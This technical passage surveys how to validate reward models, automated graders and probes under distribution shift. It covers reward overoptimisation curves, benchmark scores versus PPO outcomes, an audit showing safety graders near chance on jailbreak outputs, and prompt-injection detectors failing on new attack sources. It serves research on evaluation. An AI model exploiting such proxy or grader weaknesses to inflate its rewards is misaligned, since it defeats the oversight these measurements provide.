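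They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which grows as the optimised outputs move away from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

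Simple random error in the reward can't produce such a fall. If the proxy's reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so the true reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does. Since the gold reward eventually fell, the proxies must have had a different kind of error, perhaps one like the invented citations.

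Held-out scores were somewhat informative in this experiment. Proxies with equal loss on held-out data tended to perform about equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more training data. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence. The proxies also shared an architecture and a source of labels, so the pattern may not hold for reward models from different developers.

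Training a language model directly on preferences doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results support the rise and fall more strongly than they support that particular formula.

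Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, so at best it can help someone find the best of those. In their simplified model, this gives the limit

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

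where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. More data helps slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's part of the limit by only 37%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and a line in ln M explained 99.0%, which wasn't a significant difference. The square root's better fit was clearer for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

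These peaks are higher than a developer should expect, because the researchers used the gold model to find the best amount of optimisation. A developer has no gold model and must use a limited number of human labels to decide when to stop optimising. The researchers also selected or reweighted only responses that the original model had written, so the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write new kinds of response.

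### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 predicts how useful a reward model will be. In the first test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven evaluations in areas such as maths, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. Selecting from 16 responses is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of 1.8, so this result doesn't rule out problems when models choose from more responses.

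In the second test, they used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. The last two columns use different sets of evaluations, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | After best-of-16 | After PPO |
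|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, deliberately bad | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, deliberately bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the language model under PPO, while one that scored 23 points lower gave almost the best result. Leaving out the three deliberately bad models, the benchmark score correlates at 0.66 with the best-of-16 results and −0.72 with the PPO results. The negative correlation reflects the choice of models and shouldn't be expected elsewhere. Five of these 14 reward models had either a different base from the language model or different training prompts from those used in PPO, and they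 had high benchmark scores but poor PPO results. Among the other nine, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, while PPO results stayed between 59.5 and 60.7.

Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

SoliReward's experiments also show that reward models with almost equal accuracy can give different results when used for reinforcement learning. One reward model, trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, had an accuracy of 77.63%. Another, with an accuracy of 78.27%, also trained on pairs of passing clips and treated them as ties, which discourages the model from giving a few good clips extreme rewards. Reinforcement learning raised the video generator's motion quality score from −0.10 to 0.17 with the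 first model and to 0.33 with the second. These scores come from VideoReward, so human judgments would be needed to confirm the difference.

### Static benchmarks as a first filter

A fixed benchmark is still worth running before any of these more demanding tests. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for a typical eight-billion-parameter reward model, so a developer can screen 100 of them in about 13 hours. Every model is scored on the same items, so the results are easy to compare and repeat. A benchmark with new prompts and writers can also reveal that a model relies on cues such as the stray token in the Skywork data, which a held-out slice of the preference data would miss.

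In the PPO experiment, a cut-off of 49 would have removed all three deliberately bad reward models and kept all nine that worked well. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because the bad models had learned from reversed preferences, and testing them on held-out, correctly labelled data would have exposed them too. The cut-off would also have kept the five mismatched models, which a developer can identify without a benchmark by checking the base model and the source of the training prompts.

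Small differences above the cut-off are a poor basis for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning. It makes more sense to keep several candidates, run a short optimisation with each, and have people compare the resulting responses with those of the original model. The point to stop optimising is when the rewards keep rising but people no longer prefer the new responses.

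## Testing automated graders on new models and new kinds of output

An automated grader often marks responses from models that did not exist when its makers tested it. Even a grader with no training of its own can overfit, because researchers often revise its prompt until its grades match a sample of human labels.

### Human labels and prompt revision

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, follows the usual validation procedure:

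1. Define each label in writing and put the definitions in the grader's prompt.
2. Draw a sample of responses that covers every model, topic and type of disagreement in the study (here, 320 responses).
3. Have an expert label the sample using the same definitions.
4. Have a second expert label part of the sample (here, 100 responses) without seeing the other labels.
5. Compare the grader's agreement with the first expert to the two experts' agreement with each other.

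The grader's kappa with the expert was 0.52 for the label that records what happened to the disputed claim, and the two experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. The researchers conclude that the distinction is difficult for people as well as the grader.

The fitting happens when researchers rewrite the prompt after looking at the grader's mistakes. *PromptOps* (2026), a paper on improving grader prompts, describes a cycle in which newly labelled cases lead to revisions and the revised prompt exposes further mistakes.

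*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) measured the effect. The researchers labelled 540 responses for faithfulness to the input and repeatedly revised the prompt while running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. They held out another 108 labelled responses from the revision. The table gives weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement.

| Grader | 540 responses used for revision | 108 new responses |
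|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi | 0.712 | 0.711 |

The researchers interpret DeepSeek's drop as overfitting. A kappa from 108 responses has a standard error of very roughly 0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Kimi's agreement held up, perhaps because nobody had revised the prompt in response to Kimi's own mistakes. Kimi's 0.711 is roughly a step 3 score on the five-step scale, but it may be slightly too high because the researchers chose Kimi after seeing both results.

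### Agreement between people as a yardstick

Graders can match people on a familiar task with clear criteria. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models mark 1,994 answers against reference answers. Three trained annotators marked the same answers as correct, partly correct or wrong, and their average kappa with one another was 0.801. By the study's criteria, 27 of the models agreed with the annotators at least about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. At least five of these models had a kappa above 0.801, and others were slightly below it.

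The setting favoured the graders because they had a reference answer for every question and only four models had written the answers being graded. One of those models, Mixtral 8x22B, was also the grader with the highest kappa, so some of the answers it graded were its own. The result is good evidence for using graders to check factual answers against a key, but much weaker evidence for using them to judge harm or honesty, where no key exists.

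Matching human agreement also means less when people agree poorly. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether language models give up a position when a user attacks it. Two people who labelled the same 30 responses reached a kappa of only 0.395, and the grader's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The earlier reasoning about noisy preference labels also works for kappa. If half the responses are positive and two raters with accuracies a and b make independent mistakes, then

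κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

A kappa of 0.395 between two equally accurate annotators implies that each is right 81% of the time. The grader would be right 82% to 87% of the time. A perfect grader's kappa with either annotator would be 0.63, so a grader that matched the human kappa would be about as error-prone as one annotator. If a response is truly ambiguous, though, it has no correct label and this calculation doesn't apply.

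Human agreement, the benchmark for the grader, is uncertain when measured on a small sample. With 30 responses, a kappa near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.17, so the true human agreement could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. In *EUDAIMONIA*, six annotators labelled 90 responses in total, and the 0.05 gap between the grader's kappa and theirs could easily be sampling error.

Researchers often combine several people's labels into one. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when people disagree, comparing graders with these combined labels often makes the graders appear to match or surpass humans. Suppose three people and a grader are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of the people agree on 68% of items. The people's majority vote is right 90% of the time, so the grader agrees with the vote on 74% of items and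 seems better than the people, although it is equally accurate. The fair comparison is with a fourth, equally accurate person, who would also agree with the vote on 74% of items.

### When disagreement leads to the wrong grader

Raters in validation studies usually have to pick one answer, even if they think two are reasonable. Suppose ten people read an online comment. Two consider it toxic, three consider it harmless, and five think either answer is reasonable. If those five choose "not toxic" when they have to pick, the vote is 8 to 2 and the label is "not toxic", even though seven of the ten would accept "toxic". A website that wants to hide comments most raters would accept as toxic needs a grader that flags this one, but validation would count that flag as an error.

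Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the process with this equation:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who hold each set of reasonable answers, E accounts for lapses of attention, F describes how raters pick one answer from their set, and O is the distribution of answers that researchers see. In the example, 20% of raters accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic" and 50% accept both (θ), while researchers see 20% "toxic" and 80% "not toxic" (O). People and graders who accept both answers may choose between them differently, so they can agree about what is reasonable and still give different labels.

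The team then compared five commercial language models as graders of toxic comments. The grader selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers, the largest difference the paper reports. The size of this difference presumably also depends on assumptions about which raters would have accepted both answers, because existing datasets usually record only the one answer each rater was forced to choose. Adding a "maybe" option, or letting raters mark every reasonable answer, would collect this information directly.

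### The coin-flip audit

Safety researchers use graders to compute attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. In March 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported that four widely used safety graders did little better than chance on models' responses to these attacks.

The auditors drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods, from simply asking to automated attacks that try thousands of variations. People then rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the auditors counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. The auditors rated 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labelers for 4,272. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 6,442, which must be a slip because these two numbers add up to 6,642.)

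The audit covers three kinds of shift. Attacks can distort a model's output, different models phrase their answers differently, and some topics are harder to judge than others. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

For the main comparison, the auditors used 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. When they asked directly for harmful content, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on those from the 27B Gemma model. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. On the Llama outputs, the AUROC of another grader, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

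Combining graders did not solve the problem either. They tend to make the same mistakes, so they could all agree and still be wrong. One grader was right on 54% of all outputs but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong.

The paper reports that 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled outputs were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. It gives these as 78% and 22% of the total, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The two percentages are most likely swapped, because the paper also reports that higher ratings were rarer. That would make about 78% of the outputs harmless.

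### Outputs that another grader had already flagged

The audit's main weakness is its choice of outputs to label. The auditors first ran a fifth automated grader, StrongREJECT, on everything the attacks produced, and people rated only the outputs it flagged as harmful. The auditors did this to save labour, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal. But the filter removed these easy negatives, which graders are most likely to get right.

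Suppose attacks produce 1,000 outputs and StrongREJECT flags 100, of which 50 are harmful. A second grader is right on 50 of those 100 and on all 900 of the others. On the flagged outputs its accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip, but overall it is

(50 + 900) / 1,000 = 95%

Its AUROC could also rise from 0.5 on the flagged outputs to 0.97 on all 1,000, if it scores every flagged output higher than every unflagged one.

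The filter also lowers the score of any grader that resembles StrongREJECT. A grader that always gave the same verdict as StrongREJECT would call every output in the audit harmful, so it would score exactly 50% on the balanced set, however accurate it was on other outputs. The near-chance results show that the four graders could rarely correct StrongREJECT's false alarms, but not how accurate the graders are across all the outputs of an attack. The results also can't be compared with the high agreement in earlier validation studies, because those studies' samples included easy cases.

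The finding about inflated success rates survives, because those rates depend on flagged outputs. In the example above, a grader that flags the same 100 outputs as StrongREJECT reports twice as many harmful outputs as there are, even though it is 95% accurate. Repeated attempts make this worse, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of its outputs. With a false-positive rate of f and n independent attempts that are all harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm is

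1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 0.1% for a single attempt but more than 99.99% for 10,000 attempts, the maximum that one method in the audit uses. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before the auditors corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The audit recommends requiring several flagged outputs for each request, which gives some protection.

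The corrected rates could be too low, however, because the auditors had no labels for harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed. If people had rated 300 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and found none harmful, the auditors could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the unflagged outputs were harmful.

The evidence that accuracy varies with the attack, model and topic still partly holds. The same filter was used throughout, but it may have left harder cases for some models than for others. *Know Thy Judge* provides separate support by showing that changing only the style of a model's output raised safety graders' false-negative rate by up to 0.24 on the same dataset.

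Two other results are less secure. The outputs did not become more harmful as the attacks progressed, but according to the paper's appendix, the filter may have contributed to this by removing refusals from the early stages. The auditors also propose an easier benchmark of the 41 requests on which the graders did best, which raises average accuracy from 57% (in the text) or 53% (in a figure caption) to 70%. They chose these requests using the same labels that produced the 70%, so that figure is a step 2 score. With only a few dozen labelled outputs per request, luck alone could account for several points of the increase.

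### Newer models and unseen questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well fine-tuned graders judge responses from newer models. They trained three graders to compare a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, both written by the same model. They trained one version of each grader on responses from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B, and another on responses from newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3 12B.

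A grader had to pick the correct solution in both orders to get credit, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results for the most accurate of three training methods. All columns except the last use problems absent from training.

| Grader | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older | Trained on newer, tested on newer | Trained and tested on newer, familiar problems |
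|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% | 65.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% | 81.3% |

Graders trained on older responses lost 3 to 6 points when they moved to newer ones. But the same models also lost 3 to 5 points before any training as graders, so the newer responses seem to be harder to judge. Comparing two versions of a grader on the same newer responses removes this difference in difficulty. Here the versions trained on newer responses did 4 to 8 points better. With the other two training methods, the gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.0 points. (The paper's text reports a gain of 7.6 points for Mistral 24B under one of those methods, but the raw scores give 4.4. The 7.6 matches Ministral 8B in the table above.)

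Replacing an old grader with a newly trained one did little harm on older responses, with changes between −2.9 and +2.1 points for the graders in the table. Training the old graders further on newer responses worked less well than the text suggests. According to the raw scores, it closed about half of the gap on newer responses for the Llama grader and little or none of it for the other two.

Unfamiliar problems caused a larger drop than unfamiliar models. Graders trained on newer responses scored 6 to 10 points lower on new problems than on new solutions to problems from their training data. The untrained models' scores on the two sets were within a point of each other, so the new problems were not inherently harder. The graders had probably learned the answers to particular problems. A validation set that reuses training questions can therefore make a grader look much better than it will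 be on new questions, even if all the responses are new.

These effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The older and newer models were released within about a year of each other. The study covers only tasks with a known correct answer.

Graders are also less consistent when the responses are similar in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had graders compare every pair in both orders. The graders' verdicts were about three times as inconsistent when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers as when six models of very different ability wrote them. Even the best graders in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in almost a quarter of the comparisons between Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. People were also inconsistent, in about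 a third of comparisons on complex tasks.

The hard version resembles reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, where every response comes from the same model. A grader validated on responses from many different models may therefore be less reliable in these uses. Checking consistency takes no human labels, but it can reveal only some of a grader's faults, since a grader that always prefers the longer answer is consistent.

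### Agreement that comes from reading the same words

Routing papers often use easily computed labels, which can make a poor score look accurate. If the score and the label depend on the same part of a response, the wording of that part can make them agree even if neither measures the intended property.

On XSTest, Weon and Kang tested a score meant to identify prompts that one model refuses and another answers. The score measures how different the first 50 characters of the two responses are. Its AUROC was 0.985 when the labels came from refusal keywords in the same 50 characters, but 0.592 when they came from a language model that judged both complete responses.

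Standard openings explain much of the difference. When asked about the best way to steal a car, one model began by describing its thinking process and the other began with "I cannot provide". The openings' wording was as different as the score allows, and only one contained a refusal keyword. The score and the keyword rule therefore both indicated a disagreement, but both models went on to refuse. Of the 13 prompts that the keyword rule marked as disagreements, 11 were like this.

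Weon and Kang caution that this case is inconclusive because the labels based on complete responses are doubtful. On 109 prompts that people also checked, the language model labeled the two models as disagreeing in 15.6% of cases, and the people did so in 2.8%. Its labels for the two models' individual responses agreed well with the human ones (kappas of 0.930 and 0.715), but its labels for whether the two models disagreed did not (0.266). When Weon and Kang reduced the number of disagreements to match the human rate, there were usually too few to draw a conclusion with their method. They also note that no deployed system uses this 50-character score.

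They therefore ran a more controlled test on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the property of interest is the correctness of the answer. The proxy label depends on whether the text contains the expected answer. They kept the questions, responses, scoring method and judgments of correctness the same, and varied only how much of each response they used to compute the score and the proxy label. At 50 characters, the score's AUROC was 0.697 against the proxy label and 0.513 against correctness, a gap of 0.184. From 120 characters onwards, the gap never exceeded 0.045. Judged by the proxy label, the score therefore appeared best validated at 50 characters, where it was no better than chance at ranking correctness.

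Shared text was only part of the reason. When the researchers applied the proxy label only to the text after the first 50 characters, the score still predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.634. The openings evidently contained some information about whether the expected answer would appear later, but not about whether the response was correct. Removing the models' standard openings lowered the AUROC only to 0.604, so most of this association remains unexplained.

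Standard openings mattered much more on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. Removing them lowered the score's AUROC against the keyword label from 0.866 to 0.596, while deleting the same amount of text at random lowered it by only 0.042. Against judged refusals, the AUROC was close to chance before and after the removal (0.517 and 0.521). Someone who validated the score only against keywords would have wrongly concluded that it detected refusals well. Reading a modest sample of complete responses would have corrected the mistake.

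## Designing a test that matches the intended use

A test is less likely to mislead if its design starts from the intended use. The same six steps work for all four kinds of proxy:

1. State the decision that the proxy will serve.
2. List how the cases in use will differ from the fitting cases.
3. Choose what to hold out: single examples, or whole sources, models, topics or periods.
4. Fix the layer, prompt and threshold before scoring the held-out data.
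5. Have people label a random sample of real cases.
6. Report the result for each group of cases as well as the average.

| Proxy | A decision it might serve | How cases in use differ | Where correct answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate explainer | Which changes would reverse a loan rejection | Realistic changes to one record, not random noise | The original model |
| Probe | Which prompts to block | New kinds of attack, longer prompts, typing errors | Experts who read logged prompts |
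| Reward model | Which of 16 responses to show | Responses selected for their high reward | People who compare selected responses with ordinary ones |
| Grader | Which of two models obeys fewer harmful requests | Responses from models the grader has not met | People who mark a sample from each model |

Surrogate explainers are the easiest to test because the original model's output is the correct answer for any input. For probes, reward models and automated graders, step 5 usually takes the most work.

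### The decision

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that a medical prediction model can be valid only for a particular population and setting. One of their examples is T-MACS, which predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Tests in Manchester hospitals are the right evidence for using it in Manchester, but a London hospital would need its own tests. By the same principle, if the fitting data are plentiful and already come from the place of use, a careful test on data from the same distribution may be enough.

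The decision also determines which errors matter. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Among 100,000 prompts, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are correct is

90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, 98.9% of the same detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 8.3% on real traffic. The lower figure may be acceptable if an alert only sends the prompt to a slower and better classifier, since that classifier would check just 1.1% of traffic. But if an alert suspends the user's account, eleven out of twelve suspensions would be mistakes.

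For half of the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%. A test needs at least 3,300 harmless prompts to show this, even if the detector flags none of them. When a detector flags none of n harmless prompts, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n.

A grader can be less accurate when it is used to estimate a rate than when it is used to decide single cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. It made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled, so the estimated rate was off by only four percentage points. Using the grader to decide which recommendations to delete would result in 24 wrong decisions.

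### How use differs from fitting

Kramár and colleagues list nine kinds of error that matter for the Gemini probes, such as missing an attack in a long prompt or flagging a student's question about security. Five of the nine have examples in the training data, two in the validation data and all nine in the test data. A table of which kinds appear in each dataset shows which scores come from data that differs from the training data. Some differences are deliberate. For ordinary traffic, the researchers trained on prompts from one Google product and validated and tested on prompts from another.

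A test should also include small differences in the input, such as typos. *Latent Undertow* cites earlier research which found that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or bad grammar. It tested a linear probe by adding about three ordinary slips to each prompt, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The slips were near the end of the message, where this probe reads the activations, so scattered typos would probably do less damage. This kind of test takes little work because the typos don't change what the user wants, so the old labels still apply.

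### What to hold out

| Held out | What it imitates | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | More data from the same source | Cheap, and sufficient if the use has the same source | A proxy can succeed by recognising the source |
| A whole dataset | A new source | Exposes cues specific to one source | Needs many datasets |
| A whole model | Responses from a model released later | Suits graders and reward models | Needs responses from many models |
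| A topic | A new subject or type of attack | Shows whether the proxy learned something general | Too harsh if the finished proxy will be fitted to every topic |
| The latest period | Use after the fitting ends | Closest to deployment | A single period may be unusual |

The choice of test should depend on the list from step 2, and several differences may need to be tested together. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, includes a task in which a model identifies land use from satellite images. The model's accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the test images also came from a different period than the training images. Holding out whole datasets can't show whether a model relies on a cue that all of them share, so checking for that requires a reversed-cue test.

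The number of held-out sources limits the certainty of the result far more than the number of examples. If k sources supply n examples each, the standard error of the average score is

√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

where τ is how much the true score varies between sources and σ is how much single results vary within one. More examples per source shrink only the second term.

Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out results show how large the first term can be. The Llama probe's accuracy on the 17 datasets averages about 81%, with a standard deviation of 16 points between datasets. If the datasets were a random sample of those the probe will be used on, the 95% margin on the average would be about 8 points either way. Treating the 105,000 prompts as independent would give a margin of 0.2 points. Halving the 8-point margin would take about 68 datasets, and it couldn't be done by adding prompts from the same 17.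 Accuracy on any one new dataset is even less certain and could plausibly range from about 45% to 100%.

*Latent Undertow* also found that its leave-one-dataset-out results varied mostly with which dataset was left out. In medicine, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* similarly argues that one successful test on outside data is not enough to validate a model, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

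### Fixing the choices first

Developers can choose the layer, prompt and threshold using held-back fitting data, or using a validation source that differs from both the fitting and the test data. *WILDS* takes the second approach, for example by using wildlife photos from separate sets of cameras for training, validation and testing. Choosing models this way gave results as good as or better than choosing them using data resembling the training data. An earlier study found the opposite, but its datasets had fewer sources, which differed more from one another. A different validation source is therefore most likely to help when there are many sources and the validation data differ from the fitting data in much the same way as the data expected in use.

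Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Another version often did much better on the test data, but reporting that version would have inflated the score.

The threshold should be handled the same way, with one exception. If the operator will reset it during use by a rule that needs no labels, such as flagging the top 1% of each week's traffic, the test should apply that rule to each held-out source.

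### Harder cases or a real shift

A score can fall on a new source because the cases there are harder, or because what the proxy learned no longer applies. A reference proxy can separate these explanations. It has the same design as the original but is fitted to examples from the new source, and both are tested on the same held-out examples from that source:

total drop = (original on old source − reference on new source) + (reference on new source − original on new source)

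The first bracket estimates the difference in difficulty and the second the effect of the shift.

Fomin's data include baselines that help separate a dataset's difficulty from the effect of distribution shift. Even a probe trained on other Deepset prompts was only 80.2% accurate on Deepset, and leaving Deepset out of training lowered accuracy by only another 2.5 points, so most of the errors there come from the dataset's difficulty. Leaving out Jayavibhav lowered accuracy by 25 points, so most of that loss comes from the shift. The effect of the shift is even clearer for the Gemini attention probe. Training on long prompts cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to about 1%, so those attacks were not inherently hard to detect.

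A model's score can rise on new data even when the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested a model that predicts death after brain injury from three facts about the patient. Its AUROC was 0.71 on its development data and between 0.64 and 0.85 on 14 other datasets. On one of these it scored 0.68, and refitting it to that dataset did not change the score, so the patients there were harder to rank. On another it scored 0.72, slightly higher than on the development data, but a refitted model reached 0.79. Nieboer and colleagues scored the refitted models on the same data used to refit them, which is tolerable with three inputs. A reference probe with thousands of weights needs to be scored on examples that were not used to fit it.

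A fair reference needs about as many training examples as the original proxy had. When the new source is too small, *WILDS* replaces part of the original training data with examples from the new source. This requires fewer new labels, but the reference must fit both sources and may understate the performance achievable on the new source.

Sometimes the reference does no better than the original. *WILDS* describes a model that predicts whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police has a weapon. The model did much worse for some racial groups and locations, and training models specifically on those cases didn't help. *WILDS* concludes that the records were noisier for those groups and locations, possibly because of biased policing. More data of the same kind would not fix such a problem. A high reference score can also mislead, because the reference may have learned a shortcut that works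 only on the new source.

With too few labels to fit a reference, a tester can use the method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed. In their example, a model that predicts employment is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They train a second classifier to tell the two states' residents apart, and give the most weight to people it can't confidently place. These are the shared cases. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

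- the old source's error on shared cases, minus its error on all its cases (familiar but difficult people are more common in the new source)
- the new source's error on shared cases, minus the old source's error on them (similar people now have different outcomes)
- the new source's error on all its cases, minus its error on shared cases (unfamiliar people are harder to predict)

If the first part is large, reweighting the old training data may be enough. A large second part usually calls for new labels or new inputs, and a large third part for more examples of the unfamiliar cases. The method needs some overlap between sources, which could be a problem for probes. Fomin found that a prompt's dataset can usually be identified from its activations, so few prompts might count as shared. Cai and colleagues allow the comparison to use other features, such as topic or length, which may overlap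 more.

### Correcting a grader's rate

Suppose a grader flags 20% of a model's outputs as harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs it passes. The flagged share combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged = rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

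rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If both sensitivity and specificity are 90%, the corrected rate is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%. If specificity is only 82% on the outputs in use, the corrected rate falls to 0.02/0.72, or 2.8%. At 80% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag and the corrected rate would be zero.

A shift or a small sample can make a measured specificity eight points too high. A specificity of 90% measured on 100 harmless outputs has a 95% interval from about 83% to 94%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 4% to 17%. The recommendation study had only three negative labels for one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

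*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts well for uncertainty in its grader's measured accuracy. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar, and measured its sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) against known labels. To compute uncertainty intervals, the researchers repeatedly redrew the two error rates and the set of 82 papers. Resampling the 65,704 pairs of comments individually would have made the intervals too narrow, because pairs from the same paper are related.

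Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) favour the Rogan–Gladen formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* because it still works when harmful outputs become more or less common, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This is a strong assumption for safety graders, whose accuracy can change with the style of the output or the model that wrote it.

### Labelling a sample from the use distribution

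A random sample of real outputs, labelled by people, removes the need for this assumption. Prediction-powered inference combines the sample with the grader's marks on everything else:

rate = human rate in sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate in sample)

Suppose people find 6 harmful outputs in a sample of 200 (3%), while the grader flags 22% of the sample and 20% of all outputs. The sample apparently contains slightly too many outputs of the kind the grader flags. With λ = 0.12, the estimate becomes 3% + 0.12 × (20% − 22%), or about 2.8%. The original method sets λ to 1, and a later version chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. If the grader is nearly useless, that value is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

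The table compares methods that each use 200 human labels, for a grader that flags 20% of a very large set of outputs and has 90% sensitivity. The 95% margins are approximate and given in percentage points.

| Method | Specificity in use 90%, true rate 12.5% | Specificity in use 82%, true rate 2.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs from an earlier test where specificity was 90% | 12.5% ± 6.5 | 12.5% ± 6.5 |
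| Human labels on a random sample from use, no grader | 12.5% ± 4.6 | 2.8% ± 2.3 |
| The same sample with λ = 1 | 12.5% ± 4.3 | 2.8% ± 5.3 |
| The same sample with the best λ | 12.5% ± 3.4 | 2.8% ± 2.2 |

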